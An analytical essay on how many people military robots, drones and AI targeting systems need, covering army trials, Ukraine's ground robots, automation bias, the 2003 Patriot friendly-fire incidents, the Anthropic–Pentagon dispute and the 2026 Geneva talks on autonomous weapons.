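American civil aviation rules still bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a special waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), which presents software for supervising teams of aircraft. DARPA reported in 2019 that military drones also needed at least one operator each. At the time, it was testing a system in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes without radio contact or satellite navigation.

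In a later DARPA programme, one person directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones in field exercises at US Army urban training sites (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*). Each exercise lasted several days and used more vehicles than the one before, and the last used over 100. According to Oregon State University (2024), the swarm commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise an algorithm also estimated their workload from body sensors. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions. IEEE Spectrum reports that in one especially demanding urban experiment they were overloaded 3 per cent of the time.

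A hundred is far above what the examples with 30-second interventions suggest. The difference comes from giving one order to many robots, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains. If a 30-second order sends off ten robots, each takes up three seconds of attention. If each then works alone for 120 seconds, the formula gives 41 robots per person instead of five. This works as long as the ten robots can do the same thing. A robot that falls into a ditch or meets a family in a cellar needs individual attention again.

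The result is therefore impressive, but it is easy to read too much into it. Three per cent of a two-hour mission is under four minutes, but the overload probably came when the most was happening, and in a real attack an enemy would try to add to it at those moments. Nobody was trying to find and attack the swarm commanders, either.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how workload is affected when the number of drones changes, as it does when some are shot down or a colleague hands over a group. In the study, 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. One group watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two, while the other watched swarms of 8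 to 24 that changed by larger numbers.

Small changes in the number of drones hardly affected accuracy, though after a small decrease participants still felt some of the strain of watching the larger swarm. When eight or more drones joined at once, people did worse than when they had already been watching a swarm of the resulting size, yet they rated their workload about the same. An operator may therefore not notice that a sudden handover has overloaded them. Hunt and colleagues caution that they tested only monitoring, which software can mostly take over, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with surprises.

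Better displays may help with both. According to *FleetScape* (2026), many control systems spread information over separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. The paper proposes a virtual sand table where one person sees and directs the whole fleet in three dimensions.

### What soldiers managed in army trials

Soldiers with real ground robots have come nowhere near such numbers. In July and August 2020, the US Army held a month of trials at Fort Carson, Colorado, with four robots built from old M113 troop carriers. Soldiers steered them from two crewed control vehicles based on the Bradley (Roque, *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*). *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 soldiers from the trials. Eight worked in pairs as driver and gunner of a robot, and four crewed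 the control vehicles, so there were three soldiers per robot.

Two robot crews scored 684 and 685 out of a possible 700 points in seven live-fire exercises, and another scored 600. A crew of novices scored only 299 because they were slow to identify and hit the targets. The soldiers did much of the work by hand, although they had trained to use the automatic functions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.6 on average, and the gunners at 3.5. Brewer and colleagues attribute this partly to technical faults and a speed limit on self-driving, since the equipment was at an early stage.

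The Fort Carson trials are good evidence that two people can fight with one robot from a distance, but not that one person can fight with several. The soldiers' distrust would have kept the ratio of robots to people low even with better software. General Ross Coffman, who was in charge of the Army's programme, concluded instead that such teams would make units more effective once the technology matured, starting with a dependable wireless link (Shephard's *Recent trials help RCV thinking to evolve*). A later round of trials in Texas was the Army's largest experiment with ground robots up to then, according to the U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*. Over four weeks, soldiers trained on the equipment and practised reconnaissance and security tasks to help the Army decide which robots to buy.

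Four years after Fort Carson, the number of soldiers needed per robot had risen. The Army had planned on one control vehicle for every two robots, with a crew of five made up of a driver and two teams of two. In July 2024 a cavalry unit tried to run four robots from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024). If the third vehicle also carried five soldiers, the number per robot rose from 2.5 to 3.75. Lacdan (2024), in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, adds that the platoon needed the extra vehicle partly to talk on several radio networks at once. The ratio formula leaves out the work of talking to the company commander.

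The Army wants one soldier to run many air and ground robots from the same device, but the way it has bought them is part of the obstacle. An official quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* said that separate offices had specified separate machines without rules for connecting them, so units ended up assigning one soldier to each robot.

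The most encouraging military result comes from a simulation study that the Army Research Laboratory published on 30 September 2026. Over two weeks, 13 soldiers operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, one of the Army's planned next-generation aircraft and small drones against human-controlled opponents. Military Times reports that the soldiers adapted quickly and that their own ratings of their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. This supports the view that such a mixed team is manageable, but the study tested a single formation in defined conditions, not a brigade in the field. Self-ratings can also miss a loss of performance, as the experiment with the coloured drones suggests. And 13 people is a large crew for two ground robots and their air support, so the stable workload may be due as much to the number of soldiers as to the software.

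### The robot sergeant

A squad leader may have to direct machines as well as soldiers. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) describes a hypothetical platoon that clears a building and leaves three to five small robots, instead of a squad, to guard it. The squad can then move on with the rest of the platoon. But the soldier who controls the robots will probably have to keep fighting too, and can give them only a little attention.

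Units that tried working with machines tended to put someone in charge of them. In the experimental American platoon that Young and Winstead describe, one staff sergeant led the ground robots and another led the drones. After an exercise in California, the US Marine Corps thought squads might need an "assistant squad leader" for their new equipment, Inside Defense reports. The marines were testing over 40 technologies, including armed ground robots, small drones and tablets, so it is hard to tell how much of the equipment's burden came from the robots.

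The American platoon had 18 soldiers: nine with the ground robots, five for the drones and four in its headquarters. Young and Winstead call this the smallest structure that was thought to work. They would like another aircraft just to relay the radio signal, and that aircraft would presumably need attention too. Training was less of a problem, since the soldiers, all infantrymen, could use the equipment after a week and had mastered it after two.

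### The people behind the operator

The crew at the controls is often the smallest part of the staff. The American Reaper, a large armed drone, has a pilot and a sensor operator, who usually sit far from the war. In 2011 the US Air Force counted about 180 people for each Reaper patrol flying around the clock. A separate crew near the runway handles take-off and landing, mechanics look after the aircraft, technicians maintain the satellite links, and analysts watch the video. The pilots also flew several times as many hours a year as fighter pilots, and in 2015 the Air Force cut its daily patrols from 65 to 60 because it was short of crews.

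The Reaper probably takes fewer people per hour of surveillance than fighter jets do. A Reaper patrol watches an area for 24 hours, and fighter pilots would need many flights, with their own tankers and mechanics, to do the same. But commanders responded to the Reaper by asking for far more hours of surveillance, so the total number of people did not fall.

The US Navy designed its littoral combat ships, small warships for coastal waters, for a core crew of 40, with automation and contractors on shore doing much of the remaining work. When the USS Freedom went to Singapore in 2013, it had 50 core sailors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that they still slept only about six hours a day, compared with the Navy's standard of eight. Machinery on board can run unattended for a long time, but it still breaks, and a small crew has to repair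 it on top of standing watch. Ground robots present the same problem, because a control post staffed for a calm day has nobody spare when three machines fail at once.

Uncrewed wingmen are jet drones that fly with a fighter and take instructions from its pilot. In a training exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries (Hodges, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). The plans the Air Force set out in 2023 used the same ratio, with about 1,000 wingmen for 500 fighters. Two is a modest number, but the pilot has to direct them while flying the fighter and cannot put off dealing with an enemy jet.

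The savings in people would come mainly on the ground. Software does not need to fly regularly to stay in practice, as human pilots do. When the Air Force chose a Californian base for its first wingman unit in 2025, it expected to need substantially fewer people than for a comparable fleet of other aircraft, because the drones would fly little in peacetime. This is plausible, but it is still only a plan, and the drones would have to fly often in wartime.

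A drone also has no crew to rescue, and supervision ratios don't count the people and aircraft this saves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* gives the example of the F-15E shot down over Iran on 2 April 2026. Rescuing its two-person crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people.

Swarms still need a staff, though a smaller one. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a system in which a single operator works with a commander, an engineer who monitors the robots' condition, a field officer and field support staff.

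### How many people do Ukraine's ground robots take?

Ukraine's defence ministry counts its robots' missions but not the people who run them, though the number of drivers can be roughly estimated. The Termit robot that made 18 trips in a month drove for almost five hours per trip. If all 31,398 missions in October had taken that long, they would have required about 154,000 hours of driving. A driver working six hours a day, 25 days a month, would cover 150 hours, so Ukraine would have needed about a thousand drivers. The true number could be half or double that, since the Termit's trips may not be typical.

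Each driver also needs a drone pilot to watch the route, soldiers to load the robot, and mechanics. Even five people per driver in total would come to 5,000, well under 1 per cent of the armed forces.

Moving supplies by robot takes far fewer people than carrying them on foot, even though hardly any driver runs more than one robot. In Operation Vivaldi an average trip delivered a little over 200 kilograms, while a soldier on foot carries about 20. One robot trip therefore replaces about ten trips on foot, and a driver, a drone pilot and two loaders do the work of ten carriers. The same is true of evacuation. According to C4ISRNET's *Robots in the ranks*, General Rainey pointed out that a robot could take four stretchers at once, whereas it takes four soldiers to carry one. In both cases fewer people are needed because the robot can carry more, regardless of how good its software is.

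One Ukrainian officer reported that in the worst conditions four robots in five fail to arrive. Each delivery then takes five trips on average, which removes most of the saving in people, although the army still loses machines instead of carriers. Ground robots also need more people than the pickups used before drones made the roads too dangerous, when one driver could take several times a robot's load in a fraction of the time.

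### Fewer soldiers, or different jobs?

Carrying loads takes fewer soldiers with machines, at least compared with doing it on foot. More people can also do the job, since someone who cannot walk 25 kilometres under a load may be able to steer a robot.

In combat, machines have so far mostly moved soldiers to other jobs or added to the number needed. The Americans have used two to four soldiers per armed robot, which is no fewer than an ordinary machine-gun team needs. One of Rainey's early ideas was to add four robots and a couple of armoured vehicles to a tank company's usual 14 tanks, which would have needed ten extra soldiers. He thought the robots would be worth having because they would bring ammunition and batteries, allowing the larger company to do more. Armies that are short of recruits cannot add soldiers so easily.

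Better software could reduce staffing most in holding positions. If three soldiers take turns in a trench, replacing them with a robot that needs constant watching still takes three operators in eight-hour shifts, plus people to service it, so it saves lives without reducing staff. At an effective ratio of four robots per operator, three operators working in shifts could cover four positions that would otherwise take twelve soldiers, provided that the robots' sensors raise the alarm reliably and the attacks do not all come at once. Crews would still have to bring ammunition and batteries to all four positions every 48 hours.

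## Does the person behind the machine still decide?

A soldier who supervises more machines has less time for each decision. An operator supervising four armed robots may press the button for every shot without really deciding anything.

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch institute that does applied research for the armed forces, define meaningful human control as people making all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines may carry out these decisions but may not make them. The person deciding must also have enough time and information. In the paper's example, a self-driving car suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic, and the driver gets the blame for a crash that the car's design made unavoidable. The technology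 researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the driver's position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

### Twelve thousand targets a week

Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment and passes what it finds to the army's Delta system. The Cipher Brief reports that it can flag up to 12,000 targets a week. The software does not fire weapons. People check the targets, decide which ones are worth scarce ammunition and consider whether a strike would escalate the fighting.

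Twelve thousand targets a week is about one every 50 seconds, day and night. If an analyst spends two minutes on each, looking at the image and checking for civilians or friendly troops nearby, a week's targets take 400 hours. Ukraine could cover that with ten people working 40 hours each, so the weekly total does not by itself make checking impossible.

But targets do not arrive evenly. If a Russian attack produces 500 in an hour while five analysts are on shift, each analyst has 36 seconds per target. They could let some wait, but a lorry can drive away in a few minutes, and the infantry it is supplying may be attacking at that moment.

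Good software also makes it harder to stay careful. If 95 per cent of the flagged targets are real, an analyst who approves everything will be right 19 times out of 20 and will rarely find out about the mistakes. At 12,000 targets a week, 600 would be wrong. If two-minute checks of every target caught only half of those, preventing each mistake would take 80 minutes of work. Most of the mistakes would probably be burnt-out vehicles or decoys, but some could be a family's car. Eighty minutes of checking seems worthwhile given that risk, though it may not feel that way to a tired analyst on a busy night.

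The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may end up rubber-stamping the software's proposals, and says this has already happened in Gaza. The best-known account is by the journalist Yuval Abraham, in +972 Magazine in 2024. Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war some of them spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. They did this despite knowing the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts examine each target independently. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve Avengers' 12,000 targets in 67 hours.

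American plans point the same way. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with about 20 people, where a comparable headquarters in the 2003 Iraq war had needed some 2,000. If all 20 did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. That average of at least one every 86 seconds is weak evidence of how long people spent on each decision, because staff usually prepare many targets before a war starts and many people can work on them at once.

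Karl Hans Bläsius, an AI specialist at Trier University of Applied Sciences, thinks soldiers already cannot check machines' decisions fast enough to keep up, Sonnewald reports. The Cipher Brief recommends that armies stop pretending otherwise and write down, for each type of mission, where the human sits and how much speed or safety they lose, or escalation risk they add, by putting the human there. It also recommends requiring human approval of each attack where decisions are slow and the stakes are high.

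### Interceptors that fire without approval

By that standard, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is right not to wait for approval of each shot. Suppose 30 attack drones arrive together at 50 metres a second and the defenders detect them six kilometres away, two minutes before they arrive. If the interceptors need one minute to reach their targets, one minute is left for approvals. An operator who takes ten seconds over each drone can approve six in that time, so approving all 30 would take five operators, all alert and ready when the attack begins. If the defenders detect the drones at three kilometres, there is no time for approval.

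The targets matter as much as the speed. An attack drone has nobody aboard, and software has far fewer things it might mistake for a target in the sky than in a village street. The defenders also do not choose when the attack comes, and if they hesitate, people on the ground may die. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception in a mass attack can cause more military and civilian casualties than letting the system fire under rules that people set in advance. This is the strongest case for leaving humans out of individual decisions, and many critics of autonomous weapons accept it, including Frank Sauer, who gives the example of a frigate under missile attack.

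Tytan's interceptors keep a human in the loop, which is possible when drones come singly or in small groups. The case for Octopus depends on large attacks and few friendly aircraft in the sky. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile batteries were ready for large attacks, but there were many friendly aircraft in the sky.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer tracks objects on radar, classifies them and recommends or launches an attack, depending on its settings. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

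On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen for an unidentified object coming straight at them. They sent the standard electronic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the jet's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

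The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad, because they covered many kinds of missile from around the world. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats instead of the ones they might meet in Iraq, and it did not teach them how to spot a false alarm. The battery was also working alone, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not compare their picture with anyone else's. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had held their fire.

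The next day, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a Patriot computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Interference between Patriot radars placed too close together had probably created the false track. An officer ordered the crew to ready their launchers. The officer did not order them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The interceptors then homed in on White's jet.

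In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force attributed Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft to poor identification of those aircraft, the lack of a shared picture of the sky, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The error rate was about 0.005 per cent of sorties, although it must have been higher among aircraft that passed a Patriot. Yet friendly aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of the system's engagements. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny share of misclassified aircraft can make up a large share of the targets.

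The Tornado's crew died although a human was in the loop. The people in the Patriot battery had authority to hold fire, but their screen, their training and missing equipment all led them to the same wrong conclusion. The Hornet's pilot died after people had switched on a mode in which readying the launchers was enough to start an attack. Adding a person would have prevented the second accident more easily than the first.

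### Why people agree with machines

Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students without an aid. Most of those with the aid also followed its advice when the instruments showed it was wrong.

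Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect in a military setting in *International Studies Quarterly* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After giving an answer, participants in some cases received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. Some participants read that the adviser was highly competent, and others that it was less so.

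People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser also made a difference.

These were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. But the pattern is a concern for armies that hand out new software quickly. Ukrainian soldiers can learn some targeting functions in a day or less, which may be just enough training to put them in the group that trusts too much. Soldiers can also trust too little, and the drivers at the US Army's Fort Carson trials hardly trusted their robots at all. Training therefore has to show operators where the software fails, which takes longer than teaching them how to operate it and requires a record of those failures.

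### Deciding before the machine leaves

When there is no time for a decision during the attack, people can sometimes make it earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control. Prior control leaves time to think, discuss and ask a lawyer, but the further ahead people decide, the less they know about the situation in which the machine will act.

Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo with a naval mine and an armed boat. The torpedo follows a target that people chose when they launched it, so people made the moral decision. A mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship leaves more to the machine. A boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves even more, because its software determines what counts as one. There is no sharp line between these cases, and they leave it to experts to judge how much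 freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

An American colonel who fought in Afghanistan uses this situation to show how hard such judgements are. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. If an officer had ordered a robot that morning to attack armed people on rooftops, the robot would have followed the order exactly, and the officer would have made this choice without knowing about the apartments.

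Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping a person able to adjust the plan at the last minute. They applied some of their methods with military partners to a search-and-rescue task for soldiers and robots. Their recommendation is sensible for a robot with a reliable link, but jamming prevents last-minute adjustments and leaves only the decisions made in advance. Robots that nobody can correct, such as the Russian V2U drones without modems, therefore depend most on those decisions.

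### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Ray Ramos commanded a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol. Ramos's snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos told them to fire. They wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible.

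In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that AI should inform the decision to kill in ground combat but never make it. Ramos thinks AI might have prevented the mistaken shooting in the title by noticing contradictions between the reports. Autonomous weapons may work in the sky or on the open ocean, but in a city, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a person in a window could be hanging laundry or aiming a rifle. Soldiers judge such scenes from context and behaviour, while software compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos thinks more data will not fix this because the problem is one of judgement.

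Ramos bravely builds his argument on his own mistake, but that mistake also counts against it. He was an experienced officer with elite soldiers, good communications and aircraft overhead, and he was wrong even though every sensor and human report agreed with him. Software that is wrong less often would have spared those two Rangers, even if it did not understand what a Ranger is. Ramos could accept responsibility and software could not, which matters a great deal to armies and courts but less to the person who has been shot.

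The roboticist Ronald Arkin, formerly of Georgia Tech, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. A robot does not get frightened or want revenge. It does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until someone shoots at it. Arkin points to the US Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians.

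But much of Arkin's case applies to any arrangement that moves people out of danger. Someone steering a robot from a cellar or a distant city does not need to shoot first either, and can wait to see whether a person in a window is armed, even if the robot gets shot. Putting people in a second row could therefore improve human decisions without handing any of them to software, but armies would have to be willing to lose the robot and to give the operator more than 36 seconds.

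It is also hard to test whether machines would err less on the ground. Arkin's claim is about what future machines could do, and the misidentification rates needed to settle it for current ones are not public. A platoon leader's mistake affects one platoon, while a software fault can recur on every machine that runs the software until someone notices. The evidence for autonomy is better for aircraft and missiles, and Ramos accepts it there.

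### What American and German rules require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack. A military service generally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before developing a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and again before issuing it to troops. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement if the military need is urgent.

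Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A weapon like Octopus could fall under this exemption if a person watched it and could stop it.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reported that the Pentagon had not published the new version by late September. The memorandum keeps commanders responsible for lawful use and requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop who can stop it would meet that definition. The definition also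 allows for human approval of each attack but does not require it.

The German army's rule that a person must release every use of a weapon is stricter than the American one. But it is only a policy, and Germany has not wanted a treaty that would make it permanent.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its products. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its Claude models, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in weapons that operate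 without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy and to ensure that no supplier can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many observers see the termination clause as a response to the Anthropic case.

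The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they wanted people involved in the use of force, so they mainly disagreed about who may insist on it. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not companies, should set the rules of war. But the rule Anthropic asked for was more specific than the government's own, and the Pentagon could have settled the matter by writing its stated position into the contract. A ban by one supplier would have limited effect, since an army can buy from another.

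The restriction on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic sought would have left most of the problem with approvals in place. The US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the Washington Post reported, according to IANS. The restriction would not cover that use, because the software only proposes targets and a person can still approve them. It also would not govern how much time that person has to review them.

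### What the Geneva talks decided

States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Decisions there need consensus, so a single state can block them.

A group of government experts finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 by adopting its report by consensus, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to the UN record. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. On the last day, however, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it, IANS reports. They removed the requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack, along with language that called for weapons to be predictable and reliable.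 According to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, they also removed references to making a system's targeting decisions explainable and traceable. The final text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, but without the review requirement it no longer spells out what a person has to do.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what should follow. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating rules, and more than 100 states supported new law. Early on 21 November the conference instead gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. António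 Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted one by the end of 2026.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told The Guardian Russia had dragged out the talks in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise. Both accounts can be true, since the United States had already helped weaken the text in September. Washington was not alone in resisting a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred an agreement without legal force, and some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was enough.

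The strongest argument against that view is that existing law depends on somebody being able to foresee what an attack will hit. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would allow Octopus but not a robot that guards a road and shoots at soldiers by itself.

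States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the consensus system. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions also negotiated outside the weapons convention and got a treaty in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Lithuania left in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the countries that build most of them might still make such weapons less acceptable, but it would not put a person back in charge of choosing the V2U's targets.

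### What Washington and Beijing say about human control

The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen while delegates argued in Geneva. The American delegation in Geneva said Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it still would not commit to a binding treaty. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in November 2026. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted the following month. The governments published no joint text, and no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

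China has said for years that it supports some kind of ban on autonomous weapons, and it was among the states that said they were open to a new protocol at the Geneva talks. But its 2022 paper for those talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that can evolve by themselves. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would restrict China very little.

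Bessent's wording is similarly easy to satisfy. The officer who tells a robot in the morning to shoot armed people on rooftops, an analyst who approves a target after 20 seconds, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado all count as involved in the decision. A commitment that ruled out any of these would have to specify how much time and information the person needs. In September, American and Russian diplomats deleted the sentence that came closest to doing so, which was about reviewing targets that AI identifies.

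## How are armies reorganising around machines?

How long an operator can look at a target depends partly on decisions that armies make long before fighting, including whether the operator belongs to the infantry company that needs the strike or to a special unit elsewhere, how many officers have to agree, and who trains the people involved. Ukraine has a separate drone branch as well as robot units in its ordinary brigades, while Russia gathered many of its best drone crews in one centre, Rubicon. The United States is setting up new commands for autonomous systems but has closed an experimental drone battalion, and France plans a small robotic combat unit for 2027.

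### Ukraine builds from above and from below

In February 2024 President Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. It stands alongside the army, navy and air force and has its own regiments and brigades. Most ordinary brigades and regiments also have drone units, and these are now adding ground robots, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

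Several of the best-known robot units were formed within ordinary combat formations. The 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion dedicated to ground robots. In 2025 the Third Army Corps formed NC13, which specialises in attacking with robots. NC13 has a workshop near the front where mechanics prepare and modify the vehicles. Reuters saw one vehicle with a hose for putting out fires and another with a rack for rocket launchers. If a weapon mount keeps jamming, the operator can ask a mechanic in the same unit to look at it instead of writing to a factory.

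The Lava unit of Khartiia, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard, has grown fastest. It started as a battalion in September 2025 and became a regiment in April 2026, as Khomenko reports in *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video*. Lava uses drones and ground robots together for attacks and supply, and is developing its own AI-assisted control software.

So many units own drones and robots that they need a way to divide the front, and they tend to specialise by range, according to Xen and Creedican in *We've Seen Autonomous Warfare and We're in Trouble*. Xen is the pseudonym of an American special operations veteran who has fought alongside Ukrainian forces. Infantry battalions fly small drones from three to ten kilometres behind the front. Ground-robot units do most of the carrying in a belt extending at least 15 kilometres behind the front. Dedicated drone battalions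 work from 10 to 20 kilometres back and usually strike targets up to 80 kilometres away, while special teams attack targets more than 1,500 kilometres away.

Radio interference is harder to avoid when many units have their own drones. The Australian Army Research Centre describes jamming in Ukraine as continuous, with some of it hitting the jammer's own side. A brigade that switches on a jammer to protect its infantry may bring down a neighbouring unit's drone, and the more independent units there are, the more of them have to agree on frequencies.

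### Rubicon and the trouble with growing fast

According to Sokolov, Russian drone warfare before Rubicon relied heavily on volunteer networks, private suppliers and improvising front-line units. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, wanted a state organisation instead. In October 2024, two months after Rubicon's creation, he ordered five battalions for the army groupings fighting in Ukraine and said Rubicon would also become a major training and analysis hub.

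*Inside Rubicon* (Lee and Putiata, Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes Rubicon as a centre that does research, buys equipment, trains crews and sends them into combat. It covers machines in the air, on land and at sea. Its combat detachments have FPV crews, teams with winged attack drones, reconnaissance drones such as the Orlan-10, and squads that jam or shoot down Ukrainian drones. Rubicon made these detachments much larger so they could work independently and would not run short of supplies.

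Rubicon's detachments work for the same organisation as the people who choose its drones, so a detachment that finds a drone fails in the cold can tell them before they choose the next model. A crew that spots a Ukrainian pilot can also pass the position directly to a strike crew. Sokolov credits Rubicon with adapting successfully, for example by introducing drones guided by fibre-optic cable.

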